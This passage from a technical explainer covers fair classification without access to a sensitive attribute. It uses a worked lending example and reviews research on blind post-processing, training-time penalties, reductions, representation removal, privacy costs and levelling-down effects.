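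| Low savings, south | 660 | 9% | −1.64 | 0.30 | 0.3 | Accept a third |

The lender accepts 860 people from each group, or 57.3%, with 68.1% accuracy. If it could use A, it could reach parity with 71% accuracy. The 450 middle savers it refuses include 90 from group 0.

Region doesn't help predict repayment, but it is very useful for correcting the gap. If the lender knew only savings, middle savers would be split evenly between the groups, and changing decisions about them wouldn't affect the gap. The best way to reach parity would then be to accept every low saver as well, which means lending to everyone, at 60% accuracy. A developer who deletes every feature that doesn't help predict Y may therefore delete the ones that let a blind classifier reach parity without losing too much accuracy.

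### The rule for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, only people with a positive outcome count towards the gap. The blind rule becomes

accept if η(x) > c / (1 − λν₁(x)), where

ν₁(x) = P(A=1|X=x,Y=1)/P(A=1,Y=1) − P(A=0|X=x,Y=1)/P(A=0,Y=1),

and it refuses anyone for whom the denominator isn't positive. ν₁(x) measures how typical the features are of group 1's good borrowers as opposed to group 0's. Hou and Zhang describe this as a group-specific threshold that the developer adjusts according to how confidently the features predict the group.

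The lender's best blind rule again refuses all the middle savers in the north. It closes the rest of the gap in true positive rates by also refusing about 101 of the 660 high savers in the north, chosen at random, because this loses slightly less accuracy than accepting low savers in the south. Most low savers would default, so accepting them does little to raise group 0's true positive rate, while nearly every refusal of a high saver in the north lowers group 1's. Good borrowers in both groups then have a 62% chance of a loan, down from 91% and 71%, and accuracy is 68.3%. Oddly, the lender refuses some people with a 90% chance of repaying while it accepts southerners with a 60% chance.

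Equalized odds requires a second multiplier, for the gap in false positive rates.

### Correcting a finished model without seeing A

A developer doesn't know η(x) or ν(x) exactly but can estimate both from records that include A. Hou and Zhang do this in their experiments by fitting one model that predicts all four combinations of outcome and group. Adding the probabilities of the two combinations with a good outcome gives an estimate of η(x), and the same model gives the group probabilities.

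The developer then chooses λ using a second set of records, which also include A but were not used to fit the model. The algorithm first checks which group the uncorrected rule favours. It then looks for the smallest λ at which the gap in these held-out records is below the permitted gap minus a safety margin. Once λ is fixed, the developer no longer needs A. For each new applicant, the system computes the two estimates from the features and compares η(x) with c + λν(x).

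Searching for λ is harder when the classifier can't see A. When it can, raising λ normally shrinks the gap steadily. With a blind rule, raising λ can widen the gap if the group estimates are wrong, since the lender may then be refusing people it mistakenly thinks are in group 1. Trying a grid of values is safer than repeatedly halving the search interval, although Hou and Zhang report that halving works well in practice.

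The developer should measure the gap from the actual groups in the held-out records, because the group estimates may be wrong. The plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues also searches for a single λ, but it measures the gap through the estimated ν(x), so errors in the group model carry over into the measurement. In a simulation with 1,000 held-out records and a permitted equal opportunity gap of 8 points, Hou and Zhang found that this rule's gap averaged 9.7 points and exceeded 20 points in the worst 5% of runs. The gap under their own method averaged 4.3 points and exceeded 9.1 in the worst 5%. Their method had a higher error rate, 31% compared with 27%, partly because it kept the gap so much smaller.

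The differences are smaller on real data. Hou and Zhang predicted which Americans earn more than $50,000, using 48,842 census records with sex as the sensitive attribute. All the methods they compared had error rates of about 15%. With a permitted gap of 4 points, their method's gap averaged 2.8 points and the plug-in rule's averaged 6.6. Their method is supposed to stay within the limit 95% of the time, but the 95th percentile of the measured gap was above the limit at every setting they tried (5.9 points for a limit of 4). They had replaced the very cautious safety margin in their proof with a much smaller one, and some of the excess may also be noise in the test records. The proof and the experiment are therefore about different versions of the algorithm, which matters to a developer who needs a firm limit.

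Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, arrive at nearly the same rule by asking which of the original decisions to reverse. They give each person a bias score, which for demographic parity is proportional to

ν(x) / (η(x) − c).

The score is high when reversing the decision would narrow the gap a lot and add few errors, and negative when reversing it would widen the gap. The developer reverses decisions with a score above 1/λ. The lender's middle savers in the north score 12, its low savers in the south 8.2 and its high savers in the north 4.1, so the lender reverses its decisions for all the middle savers, then for some of the low savers, and stops there. In Hou and Zhang's comparison, this method kept close to the permitted gap on average but exceeded it in many runs.

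Xian and Zhao treat the problem as a linear program. They add a "fairness risk" to each possible decision's expected error for a given person. This risk is a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group, and the classifier picks the decision with the lowest total. Solving the linear program on a sample gives the weights. For equalized odds, the groups are combinations of A and Y, such as "group 0 and would repay". Nobody knows Y when the decision is made, so this approach has to predict group membership even when A is available.

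Xian and Zhao's fairness guarantee depends on the group predictor being multicalibrated. Roughly, if the predictor gives some people an 80% chance of being in group 1, then 80% of them should be, including within the subsets that the final rule treats differently. A predictor that is right about northerners overall but wrong about northerners with middle savings would give the lender the wrong acceptance rates. They also show that errors in the outcome model can reduce accuracy more when the permitted gap is small.

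### More than two outcomes

A lender may want to choose between refusing, a small loan and a large loan. Parity in refusals doesn't guarantee parity in large loans, so each option needs its own correction. Zhang and colleagues derived the best blind rule for this case. For demographic parity, option j gets the score

η_j(x) + Σ_a λ_{j,a} (1 − P(A=a|X=x)/P(A=a)),

where η_j(x) is the probability that j is the correct option, and the lender chooses the option with the highest score. If group a gets large loans too often, a positive λ for that combination lowers the score of a large loan for people with features typical of a and raises it for everyone else. With three options and four groups there are twelve multipliers to set instead of one.

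Earlier results usually assumed that scores vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues assume only that some rule satisfies the constraint exactly. This is always true for the three standard criteria, because giving every applicant the same decision satisfies them. Their theorem therefore covers data like the lender's, which has only a few kinds of applicant and many tied scores.

To make the multipliers easier to compute, they also solve a smoothed version in which the classifier picks each option at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). If two options have scores of 0.7 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the classifier picks the better one only 88% of the time. A smaller τ makes the choice less random but the optimisation harder. They use the result both for post-processing and for training a model from scratch, and prove that both methods approach the best possible trade-off as the data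 grow.

### Changing the training records

All these post-processing methods estimate how likely each new applicant is to belong to each group. A bank that is not allowed to consider race would probably find it hard to justify that estimate to a regulator. If the correction happens in training instead, the finished model contains no explicit estimate of A, although it may make the same decisions.

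The simplest such method changes the training labels. Kamiran and Calders (2009), in *Classifying without Discriminating*, rank people with an ordinary model. They then relabel the lowest-ranked successes in the favoured group as failures, and the same number of the highest-ranked failures in the other group as successes, until both groups have the same success rate in the training labels. This method needs A only in the training records, and any learning algorithm can use the altered data.

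The lender's records contain 1,035 people in group 1 who repaid and 765 in group 0, so it relabels 135 people in each group to bring both counts to 900. If it then trains the best possible blind classifier on the new labels, no decision changes and the gap remains 30 points. The apparent repayment rate of middle savers in the north falls only from 60% to 57%, which is still above one half, and low savers in the south still look like bad risks. Xian and Zhao warn that cleaning the data doesn't generally guarantee a fair model.

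Equal success rates in the training records do not guarantee equal decisions. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate how to change the proportion of each combination of group and outcome so that the best ordinary classifier on the altered data is also the best fair classifier on the real population. The developer can then resample the data to match those proportions.

### Penalising the link between score and group

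Another family leaves the data alone and changes what the training procedure minimises. Acceptance rates are awkward to put into such an objective because they change in jumps: a tiny change in a score does nothing until the score crosses the threshold. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, therefore replaced the decision with the score itself. They limit the covariance between A and the model's score f(x), where the model accepts people with f(x) > 0:

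| average of (a − P(A=1)) f(x) | ≤ a chosen limit.

For a linear model, this is a simple constraint that standard software can handle. It requires A for every training record but not at test time.

Covariance is only a stand-in. If it is zero, the average score is the same in both groups, but the share of people above the threshold may not be, since a few very high scores can offset many low ones. It might seem to follow that the method can't find the best rule. Song and colleagues show that it can, if the developer uses the covariance as a penalty and adjusts its strength. The penalised objective is

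average log loss + μ × average of (a − P(A=1)) f(x),

where log loss is the usual penalty for inaccurate predictions in logistic regression. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the trained score converts to the probability

η(x) − μ(P(A=1|X=x) − P(A=1)).

The subtracted term is λν(x), with λ = μP(A=1)P(A=0). The model accepts when the result is above one half, which is the best blind rule. The lender reaches parity at μ = 0.489, and can find this value by checking acceptance rates on held-out records. A rigid model may not be able to represent the ideal rule, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

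μ also has a limit, because the expression above must stay between 0 and 1 to be a probability. The value for the lender's high savers in the south is the first to reach a bound. It starts at 0.9 and reaches 1 when μ is 0.867. Beyond that, training can always improve the objective by raising their scores further, so there is no solution to converge to. In a simulation where the limit was 1.18, Song and colleagues found that the method stayed close to the best rule below the limit and got rapidly worse above it.

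Other losses can replace log loss if their slopes meet certain conditions at a score of zero, where decisions change. For demographic parity, the accuracy and fairness terms have to change at matching rates when the score changes slightly. If only the rates differ, the developer gets the best rule for a different λ, so the mismatch does little harm if she sets the penalty by measuring the real gap. Zhang and colleagues blame smooth stand-ins for the poor results of many training-time methods. Stand-ins can lose accuracy, but this result weakens the objection because well-matched ones don't have to.

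Song and colleagues also used the method to predict serious delinquency in 150,000 American credit records, using age in training but not at test time. Without a penalty, the equal opportunity gap between borrowers under 25 and everyone else was 12.7 points. At the best penalty setting, it was 0.15 points, with no loss in accuracy. At a bit more than twice that setting, the gap was 49 points in the other direction.

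The 0.15 is less impressive than it looks, because Song and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, and only about 220 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25, so the margin of error on their rate is several points. A positive outcome in this dataset means failing to pay, so the method equalised the share of future delinquents that the model catches in each age group. This is different from giving creditworthy young people the same chance of a loan. The 49-point reversal is the more useful result because it shows that a stronger penalty is not always fairer.

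### Reducing fairness to weighted errors

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid stand-ins for the fairness measure by turning the problem into a series of ordinary classification problems. For a fixed λ, finding the best blind rule for demographic parity is the same as minimising errors with weights that depend on group:

- a wrongful acceptance in group a costs c + λν(a);
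- a wrongful refusal in group a costs 1 − c − λν(a).

At the lender's λ of 0.122, a wrongful acceptance has a weight of 0.74 in group 1 and 0.26 in group 0, and these weights are reversed for a wrongful refusal. The learner uses A to look up the weights but takes only X as input. The method's main attraction is that it works with any algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

The right λ is unknown at the start, so the procedure alternates between two steps. First, the learner finds the best classifier for the current weights. The procedure then measures the gap and raises λ if group 1 is still too far ahead, or lowers it if the correction has gone too far. This can be seen as a game between one player who tries to minimize errors and another who penalizes violations. The solution is the point at which neither can do better.

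In the lender's game, the learner accepts all high and middle savers while λ is below 0.083. Above 0.083 it rejects middle savers in the north, which leaves group 0 behind by 12 points. Above 0.122 it accepts every low saver in the south, which puts group 0 ahead by 24 points. λ then falls, the learner switches back, λ rises again, and the learner keeps alternating between the last two classifiers. Neither has parity, but using the one with the 12-point gap two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time does, and this is the same lottery as in the best blind rule.

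The method therefore returns a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. Random selection is fine in theory but hard to justify to an applicant, who might get a different answer by applying again. Training many classifiers in succession also takes much longer than adjusting a finished one. Xian and Zhao found that their post-processing did better than existing training-time methods when the permitted gap was small.

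### Removing group information from the representation

Neural networks turn the features into an internal representation Z before they compute a score. If Z is statistically independent of A, any decision that depends only on Z satisfies demographic parity, whatever the threshold. Developers can aim for this by training a second network, the adversary, to guess A from Z. With L_Y for the error in predicting the outcome and L_A for the adversary's error, the main network minimises

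L_Y − γL_A,

while the adversary minimises L_A. A larger γ puts more weight on hiding the group. Zeng and colleagues note that the two opposing goals can make training unstable.

Independence of Z is a much stronger requirement than equal acceptance rates. Suppose the lender wants to sort its six kinds of applicant into categories that contain the same share of each group. It must put high savers in the north with low savers in the south, high savers in the south with low savers in the north, and middle savers in both regions together, or merge these categories further. In each category 60% of people repay, so the categories contain no information about repayment, and the lender can do no better with them than lend to everyone. A representation that involves a lottery could do better, but the lender only needed equal acceptance rates, which it could have had at 68.1% accuracy.

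*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing group information can create new bias. If 69% of one group and 51% of the other repay, a model with equal acceptance rates has to make different kinds of mistakes in the two groups. Its error rates in the two groups must also add up to at least 18 percentage points, the difference in repayment rates, even if the lender knows in advance who will repay.

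They tested this on five tabular datasets and two tasks with chest X-rays. To create a large difference between the groups, they deleted half of the positive cases from one of them. They then compared ordinary training with two kinds of removal. The first makes Z independent of A overall. The second makes it independent only among people with the same outcome, which in theory gives equalized odds. These are the resulting gaps in equalized odds, in percentage points:

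| Task | Ordinary training | Independent overall | Independent within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays, edema | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Full removal reduced the demographic parity gap to between 1 and 5 points in all seven tasks, as intended. But it widened the equalized odds gap in four of them and made the models worse at ranking people. On the Dutch data, the chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 90% to 71%. Removal within each outcome narrowed the equalized odds gap in six tasks and lowered ranking accuracy by at most 3 points. The exception, Communities and Crime, had fewer than 80 records for one of the groups.

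These results partly reflect the known conflict between fairness criteria, and a developer who wants parity may accept the trade-off. But they also count against the more common hope that a model without group information will be fair in every sense. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had failed to remove the information. This fits the X-ray results, where the equalized odds gap shrank even though a separate model could still partly recover the patient's group from Z after removal. It doesn't fully explain the results on COMPAS, which also improved although removal was more complete. The large differences between groups were partly artificial, so the harm may be smaller in ordinary data.

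Removal within each outcome also works better than full removal when the population changes. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data where both groups had the same share of positive cases, then tested them after deleting three quarters of the positive cases from one group. The demographic parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points with full removal, while the equalized odds gap went from 5 to 3 points with removal within each outcome. A lender whose applicants change from year to year would have to keep checking a model trained with full removal, which requires new records that include A.

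## What deciding without the attribute costs, and who pays

The lender can reach demographic parity without seeing anyone's group, but with 68.1% accuracy instead of the 71% it could reach using the attribute. It loses accuracy because it has to guess group from other features. A blind rule can only treat two groups differently by treating their typical features differently, so it does worse when those features are poor predictors of group. Much of the burden falls on people whose features are typical of a group they don't belong to.

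### Guessing the group

Lipton and colleagues showed that a blind rule can copy any aware rule if the features determine the attribute. They add that training for parity pushes a model towards such a copy. Group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to narrow a gap in acceptance rates, so a flexible enough blind model will do best by inferring each person's group and applying that group's threshold. This gives developers an odd incentive to add features that predict the attribute, since these can improve a blind model's results even if they are useless for predicting the outcome, as region is for the lender.

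Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for this behaviour in neural networks trained on photographs of celebrities. They took nine of the dataset's yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling", "young" and "male", and used every pair as outcome and sensitive attribute, for 72 combinations. For each combination, they trained networks with twelve different penalties on the gap in positive decisions, then fitted a linear model to predict the attribute from each network's last internal layer. Stronger penalties went with more accurate predictions of the attribute in 71 of the 72 combinations, and significantly so in 62. For networks that predicted the label "attractive", with sex as the attribute, the linear model's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

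A network might contain information about sex without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues also examined the decisions. They trained another network with two outputs, f for the outcome and g for the attribute, and looked for the weights at which

f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂ > 0

best reproduced the decisions of the penalised network. The match was about as close as between two penalised networks trained from different random starting points. Then they replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other sex. For the networks with the smallest gaps, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they simply retrained a network. The figure reached 35% for networks trained on relabelled data, the method of Kamiran and Calders. In a task where the penalty had only narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and it was hard to tell whether the network was using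 sex at all.

Because the test works on an imitation of the network, it can't prove that any particular person got a different decision because of sex. Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that some methods behave this way on some datasets. They didn't analyze methods that remove group information from a network's representation, and they don't expect the finding to apply to those methods. Sex is also much easier to guess from a face than most sensitive attributes are from a loan application.

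The best blind rule still relies on a guess about each person's group, though, whatever kind of model a developer uses. The formula for the best blind classifier already contains the group probabilities, and Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved the equivalent for predicting a number, such as a candidate's salary. They looked for the blind prediction with the smallest average squared error among those with the same distribution in both groups. Under mild conditions, this prediction depends on a person's features only through η(x), here the expected salary, and a second quantity proportional to ν(x), the term that shifts the threshold in the best blind classifier. Two candidates with the same expected salary can therefore get different predictions only if their features suggest different groups. The proof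 covers only two groups, demographic parity and the best prediction. Predicting the same salary for everyone would satisfy parity without any guess about groups, but it would be inaccurate.

### Accuracy at the same acceptance rates

A developer who has the attribute can ignore it, so she can also use any blind rule. Having the attribute therefore never raises the lowest achievable error under any fairness criterion. Song and colleagues relate the two problems in the other direction, treating the aware problem as a special case of the blind one in which the estimated probability of belonging to group 1 is always 0 or 1.

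Lipton and colleagues proved that if a blind rule matches the best aware rule's acceptance rate in each group, the blind rule is less accurate unless the two rules make identical decisions. The aware rule gives each group's places to the members with the highest chance of a good outcome. Because the number of places is fixed, a blind rule that accepts someone else must turn away a person in the same group who had a better chance, which adds expected errors.

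At exact parity, the blind lender accepts 860 people from each group. In group 0, it accepts 200 low savers and refuses 90 middle savers. An aware lender also making 860 loans per group would replace 90 of those low savers with the middle savers, and would make 20 such replacements in group 1. Each of these 110 replacements removes 0.6 expected errors, for a total of 66. The blind rule makes 88 more errors than the best aware rule. The other 22 arise because the best aware rule accepts 50% of each group rather than 57.3%.

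The theorem doesn't cover equal opportunity, but the general point about ignoring the attribute A still applies. The lender's loss is a little larger under this criterion, with 68.3% accuracy without A and 71.6% with it.

### When the features barely reveal the group

The lender is fairly lucky, since region alone identifies the group 80% of the time. Suppose another lender has two equally common kinds of applicant: good risks, with a 90% chance of repaying, and bad risks, with a 10% chance. The two groups are the same size, and group 1 makes up 52% of the good risks and 48% of the bad ones. Accepting all the good risks and rejecting all the bad ones is 90% accurate and gives acceptance rates of 52% for group 1 and 48% for group 2.

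A lender that knows A can halve this 4-point gap by refusing about one in 26 of group 1's good risks, which lowers its accuracy to 89.2%. A blind lender has to refuse half of all the good risks to do the same, and its accuracy falls to 70%. Each of its refusals does little to narrow the gap, because nearly as many of the refused applicants come from group 0 as from group 1.

The multiplier λ, which sets how far the rule moves its thresholds, reflects this difference. ν(x) is only 0.08 for the good risks, so λ must reach 5 before the blind threshold c + λν(x) rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the rule starts to refuse them. With the attribute, λ = 0.2 is enough.

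Hou and Zhang worked out how large λ can become as the permitted gap α shrinks. For an aware rule, λ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on α. The threshold for group 1 rises with λ, and once it reaches 1, the rule accepts nobody in that group and so can no longer favour it. For equal opportunity with c = 1/2, the threshold reaches 1 at λ = P(A=1,Y=1)/2, which is always less than one half.

A blind rule has a much higher ceiling. It accepts a person only if the benefit, η(x) − 1/2, exceeds a charge for her effect on the gap, which for demographic parity is λν(x). Added up over everyone the rule accepts, the charges come to λα, because a corrected rule uses the whole permitted gap. The benefits come to at most 1/2. So

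λα ≤ 1/2, or λ ≤ 1/(2α).

Hou and Zhang proved that for any α there are populations, with features that contain little information about the group, in which λ is of the order of 1/α. This growth is a worst case across populations. Within a single population, λ can level off as α shrinks, as it does at 5 in this example.

A large λ also magnifies errors in estimating ν(x). When λ is 5, an error of 0.02 moves that person's threshold by 0.1, enough to change many decisions. An aware rule for demographic parity avoids this because its ν depends only on group sizes. In Hou and Zhang's analysis, one part of the blind classifier's error above the ideal grows with λ times the uncertainty in the measured gap, and another with λ times the error in predicting the group. If α is smaller than the typical error in predicting the group, for some populations no method can reliably meet the limit and also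 come close to the ideal rule's accuracy. Xian and Zhao had found a 1/α dependence in their algorithm, and Hou and Zhang showed that no algorithm can avoid it.

A stricter limit increases λ, which increases the effect of every error in the estimates. The best classifier can therefore be harder to find, even though there are fewer to choose from.

Their simulation shows how much this can matter. It uses equal opportunity as the fairness criterion and five features whose averages differ between the four combinations of group and outcome. The table gives error rates for the ideal rule and for their algorithm, which used 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for setting λ.

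| Permitted gap | Blind, ideal | Blind, algorithm | Aware, ideal | Aware, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 21.7% | 25.3% | 15.5% | 17.0% |
| 14 points | 23.5% | 28.6% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| 8 points | 26.3% | 31.2% | 16.1% | 18.3% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 adds 4.6 points to the ideal blind rule's error and only 0.6 to the ideal aware rule's. Without A, the algorithm also falls further short of the ideal. Correction accounts for only part of the difference between the blind and aware columns, because A probably also helps to predict the outcome in these data. Its predictive value would explain much of the 6-point difference at the loosest limit.

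### Comparisons on real records

When Hou and Zhang predicted income from census records, the error rate was about 15% with or without sex as an input, for every permitted gap from 4 to 10 points. There was little to correct, because the gap in true positive rates averaged under 10 points even at the loosest limit. The features also include marital status, which probably helps to identify a person's sex when combined with the others.

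Lipton and colleagues found larger differences. They applied a blind method, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, to five public datasets, with sex or marital status as the attribute. They then set group-specific thresholds that matched the blind method's accuracy and compared the two approaches by the ratio of the groups' positive decision rates, where 100% means parity.

| Prediction | Accuracy of both | Ratio, blind method | Ratio, group thresholds |
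|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing | 89% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 74% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | 79% | 84% | 100% |

The disadvantage of blindness is probably smaller than these figures indicate, because the blind method is only an approximation and a better one would have narrowed some of the differences. On the income and credit data it left the ratio slightly worse than no correction, and on the credit data it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat this particular method, and that group thresholds set an upper limit on how well any blind method can do.

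The two-output network of Lohaus and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it predicts the attribute and then shifts the decision much as group thresholds would. They required it to cut the gap by 80% in eight tasks with the celebrity photographs. Its accuracy was at most 0.8 points below that of thresholds based on the recorded attribute, and slightly higher in one task. The usual penalty on the gap missed this target in seven of the eight tasks, so a poor choice of method can do more harm than deciding without the attribute.

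When the other features nearly reveal a person's group, a blind rule makes almost the same decisions as a rule that uses the attribute. Leaving out the attribute therefore has little downside, but it also changes little.

### Keeping the attribute private

A bank that is not allowed to hold data on race could ask a regulator to help train its model using records the bank never sees. The finished model might still leak information about the people in those records. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) therefore require differential privacy, which means that changing one person's recorded attribute must have very little effect on the probability of any result. A standard way to achieve this is to add random noise in proportion to the largest effect one person's record could have.

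The lowest error a lender can achieve when false positive rates may differ by at most γ can depend more on one person's data if the classifier may not use the attribute A. With m people in the data, one person can change this error by at most the order of 1/m if the classifier may use A, but by as much as the order of 1/(γm) if it may not. Ignoring constants, a limit of 2 percentage points (γ = 0.02) could therefore require fifty times as much noise without A as with it.

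Their proof uses a lender that, without the attribute, can only refuse everyone, accept everyone who has a certain feature, or choose between these two rules at random. Suppose that accepting people with the feature produces a gap of exactly 2 points, which is the limit. If correcting one person's group in the records then raises the measured gap to 2.1 points, the blind lender has to refuse everyone about 5% of the time to get back to 2. A lender that can use the attribute can instead choose, about 0.1% of the time, to accept everyone in the group that is behind, so its error hardly changes.

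Jagielski and colleagues also tested two private algorithms on records of about 2,000 American communities, to predict which had high rates of violent crime. A private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, which uses the attribute, achieved a good balance of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy. A private version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, which doesn't use the attribute at test time, could not. Jagielski and colleagues expect the blind algorithm to achieve that balance with about ten times as much data. The two algorithms differ in more than their access to A, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of blindness. The theorem does, but only for estimating the lowest error, which is a narrower task than training a classifier.

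### Who loses a place and who gains one

Average accuracy doesn't show what happens to individuals. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to a company that had always hired on work experience alone. The men had about 11 years of it on average and the women about 5, so the company hired far more men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then trained a blind model to equalise hiring rates, and it nearly did, but by favouring long hair. Several women with 12 or more years of experience would have been hired under the old rule, but the model rejected them because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with less experience were hired instead.

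Lipton and colleagues concede that few employers would use hair length in a hiring model, so they repeated the exercise with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Reviewers had accepted men and women at almost the same rate. To create a bias, Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to refusals. The other features, such as country and area of interest, predicted sex poorly. Given a random woman and a random man, a model could tell which was which 59% of the time. In the half of the data kept for testing, some 4,500 applicants, the blind correction turned 43 acceptances into refusals. Five of those applicants were women, whom the correction was supposed to help, though five is a small number and the bias was artificial. Many of the people who benefited were men with features more typical of women.

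The lender harms more of them. These are the decisions that change when it moves from its uncorrected rule to exact parity without the attribute:

| | Lose a loan | Gain a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 360 middle savers | 20 low savers |
| Group 0 | 90 middle savers | 200 low savers |

Group 0 gets 110 more loans in total, but that figure overstates the benefit to the group. Of the 90 people who lose a loan, 54 would have repaid it, while only 60 of the 200 who gain one will. Group 0 therefore has 6 more repaid loans and 104 more defaults. An aware lender that gave group 0 the same 110 extra loans would give them all to low savers and refuse no middle savers, which would lead to 33 more repayments and 77 more defaults.

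Defaults can hurt borrowers as well as lenders. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, point out that defaulting may damage a borrower's credit score, and that more defaults make her group look riskier. Attribute-aware corrections also have this problem when they lower group 0's threshold, but they start with the applicants most likely to repay.

Divol and Gaucher proved that a blind score can't satisfy demographic parity and also rank the members of each group as η(x) does, unless η(x) already satisfies parity. They assume that nobody's features reveal their group with certainty. If the two rankings agreed, each value of the fair score would correspond to a single value of η. This correspondence would be the same in both groups, because people from either group can have any given set of features. The fair score has the same distribution in both groups, so η would too, and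 would therefore already satisfy parity.

They also found that when a blind lender raises c, the cut-off it would use without a fairness constraint, it accepts fewer people overall, but the new best fair rule may accept an applicant whom the old one refused. This doesn't happen in every population, or to the 3,000 applicants at the cut-offs considered so far, but Divol and Gaucher show how to construct cases where it does.

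A lender that knows A can protect group 0 by requiring that no one in that group lose a loan because of the correction. A blind lender can guarantee this only by extending the guarantee to everyone with the same features. Members of group 0 appear among the high and middle savers in both regions, so the lender would have to keep all its existing borrowers. It could then close the gap by accepting 550 of the 660 low savers in the south. Both groups would have an acceptance rate of 83%, but the lender would have more defaults, and its accuracy would be 66.7%, which is 1.4 points below the best blind rule.

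### When both groups lose

With the attribute, the best correction for demographic parity or equal opportunity never makes group 0 worse off on the measure being equalised. Yang and colleagues proved that this guarantee disappears without it, and that both groups can lose or both can gain. The lender's acceptance rates show how:

| Permitted gap | Aware: group 1, group 0 | Blind: group 1, group 0 | Accuracy: aware, blind |
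|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% | 74.0%, 74.0% |
| 20 points | 70%, 50% | 67%, 47% | 73.0%, 72.3% |
| 12 points | 62%, 50% | 56%, 44% | 72.2%, 71.0% |
| 6 points | 56%, 50% | 57%, 51% | 71.6%, 69.5% |
| Exact parity | 50%, 50% | 57%, 57% | 71.0%, 68.1% |

When the gap in acceptance rates is limited to 12 points, the blind lender refuses the 450 middle savers in the north and changes no other decisions. Of these, 360 belong to group 1 and 90 to group 0, so acceptance falls from 80% to 56% in group 1 and from 50% to 44% in group 0. This is a clear case of levelling down, because nobody gains a loan and the group that was already behind also loses some.

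Yang and colleagues call people like those 90 "masked" candidates, because they belong to one group but their features look typical of the other. A blind correction can therefore take loans away from masked members of group 0 and give loans to masked members of group 1.

Masked candidates also make the correction less efficient. Suppose the lender refuses n people with similar features, and a share m of them belongs to group 0. Group 1 loses n(1 − m) acceptances and group 0 loses nm. With two groups of equal size, the gap narrows as much as if the lender had refused

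n(1 − m) − nm = n(1 − 2m)

people in group 1 alone. An aware lender needs 270 refusals to narrow the gap from 30 points to 12. In the north 20% of middle savers are masked, so the blind lender needs 270/0.6, or 450. If 40% were masked, it would need 1,350, and 540 of them would be members of group 0.

When the limit drops below 12 points, the lender starts to accept low savers in the south, most of whom belong to group 0. That group's acceptance rate then recovers. It returns to 50% at a gap of 6.6 points and rises to 57% at exact parity. Under any limit between 6.6 and 30 points, group 0 gets fewer loans than it would with no correction. A regulator who chose a moderate limit as a cautious first step could do more harm to group 0 than one who insisted on parity. Yang and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal can't happen when the lender uses the attribute.

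A lender that judged the correction by repayment alone could miss the damage. With a gap of 12 points, the share of accepted borrowers who repay rises from 79% to 87% in group 1 and from 72% to 74% in group 0, because the lender no longer lends to some of its riskier customers.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which both groups must move in the same direction. For each set of features, they calculate

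(η(x) − c)/ν(x),

which is the value of λ at which the decision changes. Suppose every value on the side typical of group 1 is no higher than any value on the side typical of group 0. Then the rule reaches its limit through refusals alone, before it accepts anyone new, and neither group's rate can rise. If the order is reversed, the rule needs only new acceptances, and neither group's rate can fall.

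These conditions are strict. Since group 1 starts ahead, the condition for levelling down can hold only if the uncorrected rule already refuses everyone whose features are more typical of group 0. The lender doesn't meet this condition, because it accepts high savers in the south, yet both its groups lose. The theorem therefore proves that levelling down can happen but gives little indication of how common it is.

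The result also depends on how the lender weights each kind of mistake. If it gave a wrongful acceptance a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, its uncorrected decisions would be the same, but accepting low savers in the south would now narrow the gap with the least added weighted error. The lender would reach parity by accepting 550 of them, and acceptance would rise to 83% in both groups. Parity can therefore level acceptance up or down for the same applicants, depending on the weight the lender gives a wrongful acceptance.

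Exact equality doesn't prevent levelling down either. The lender's blind rule for equal opportunity makes creditworthy applicants in both groups worse off, while its aware rule leaves those in group 0 as well off as before.

Access to the attribute is not a complete safeguard. Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates separately, but not equalized odds, which combines two constraints. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes thresholds that met equalized odds while predictive performance fell by a similar amount in every subgroup. An audit that reported only the gap in error rates between groups would have recorded an improvement. This kind of loss, which is different from a loss of acceptances, can occur because the group that is hardest to predict limits the error rates that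 all groups can share.

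## Working from an estimated attribute

A lender that is not allowed to ask about race can still estimate it. The US census shows how common each race is among people with a given surname and among residents of a given neighbourhood, and the lender has every applicant's name and address. Whether the estimate is accurate enough depends on its use, since an error that barely affects a total for 100,000 applicants can lead the lender to deny one applicant a loan.

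### Surname and address

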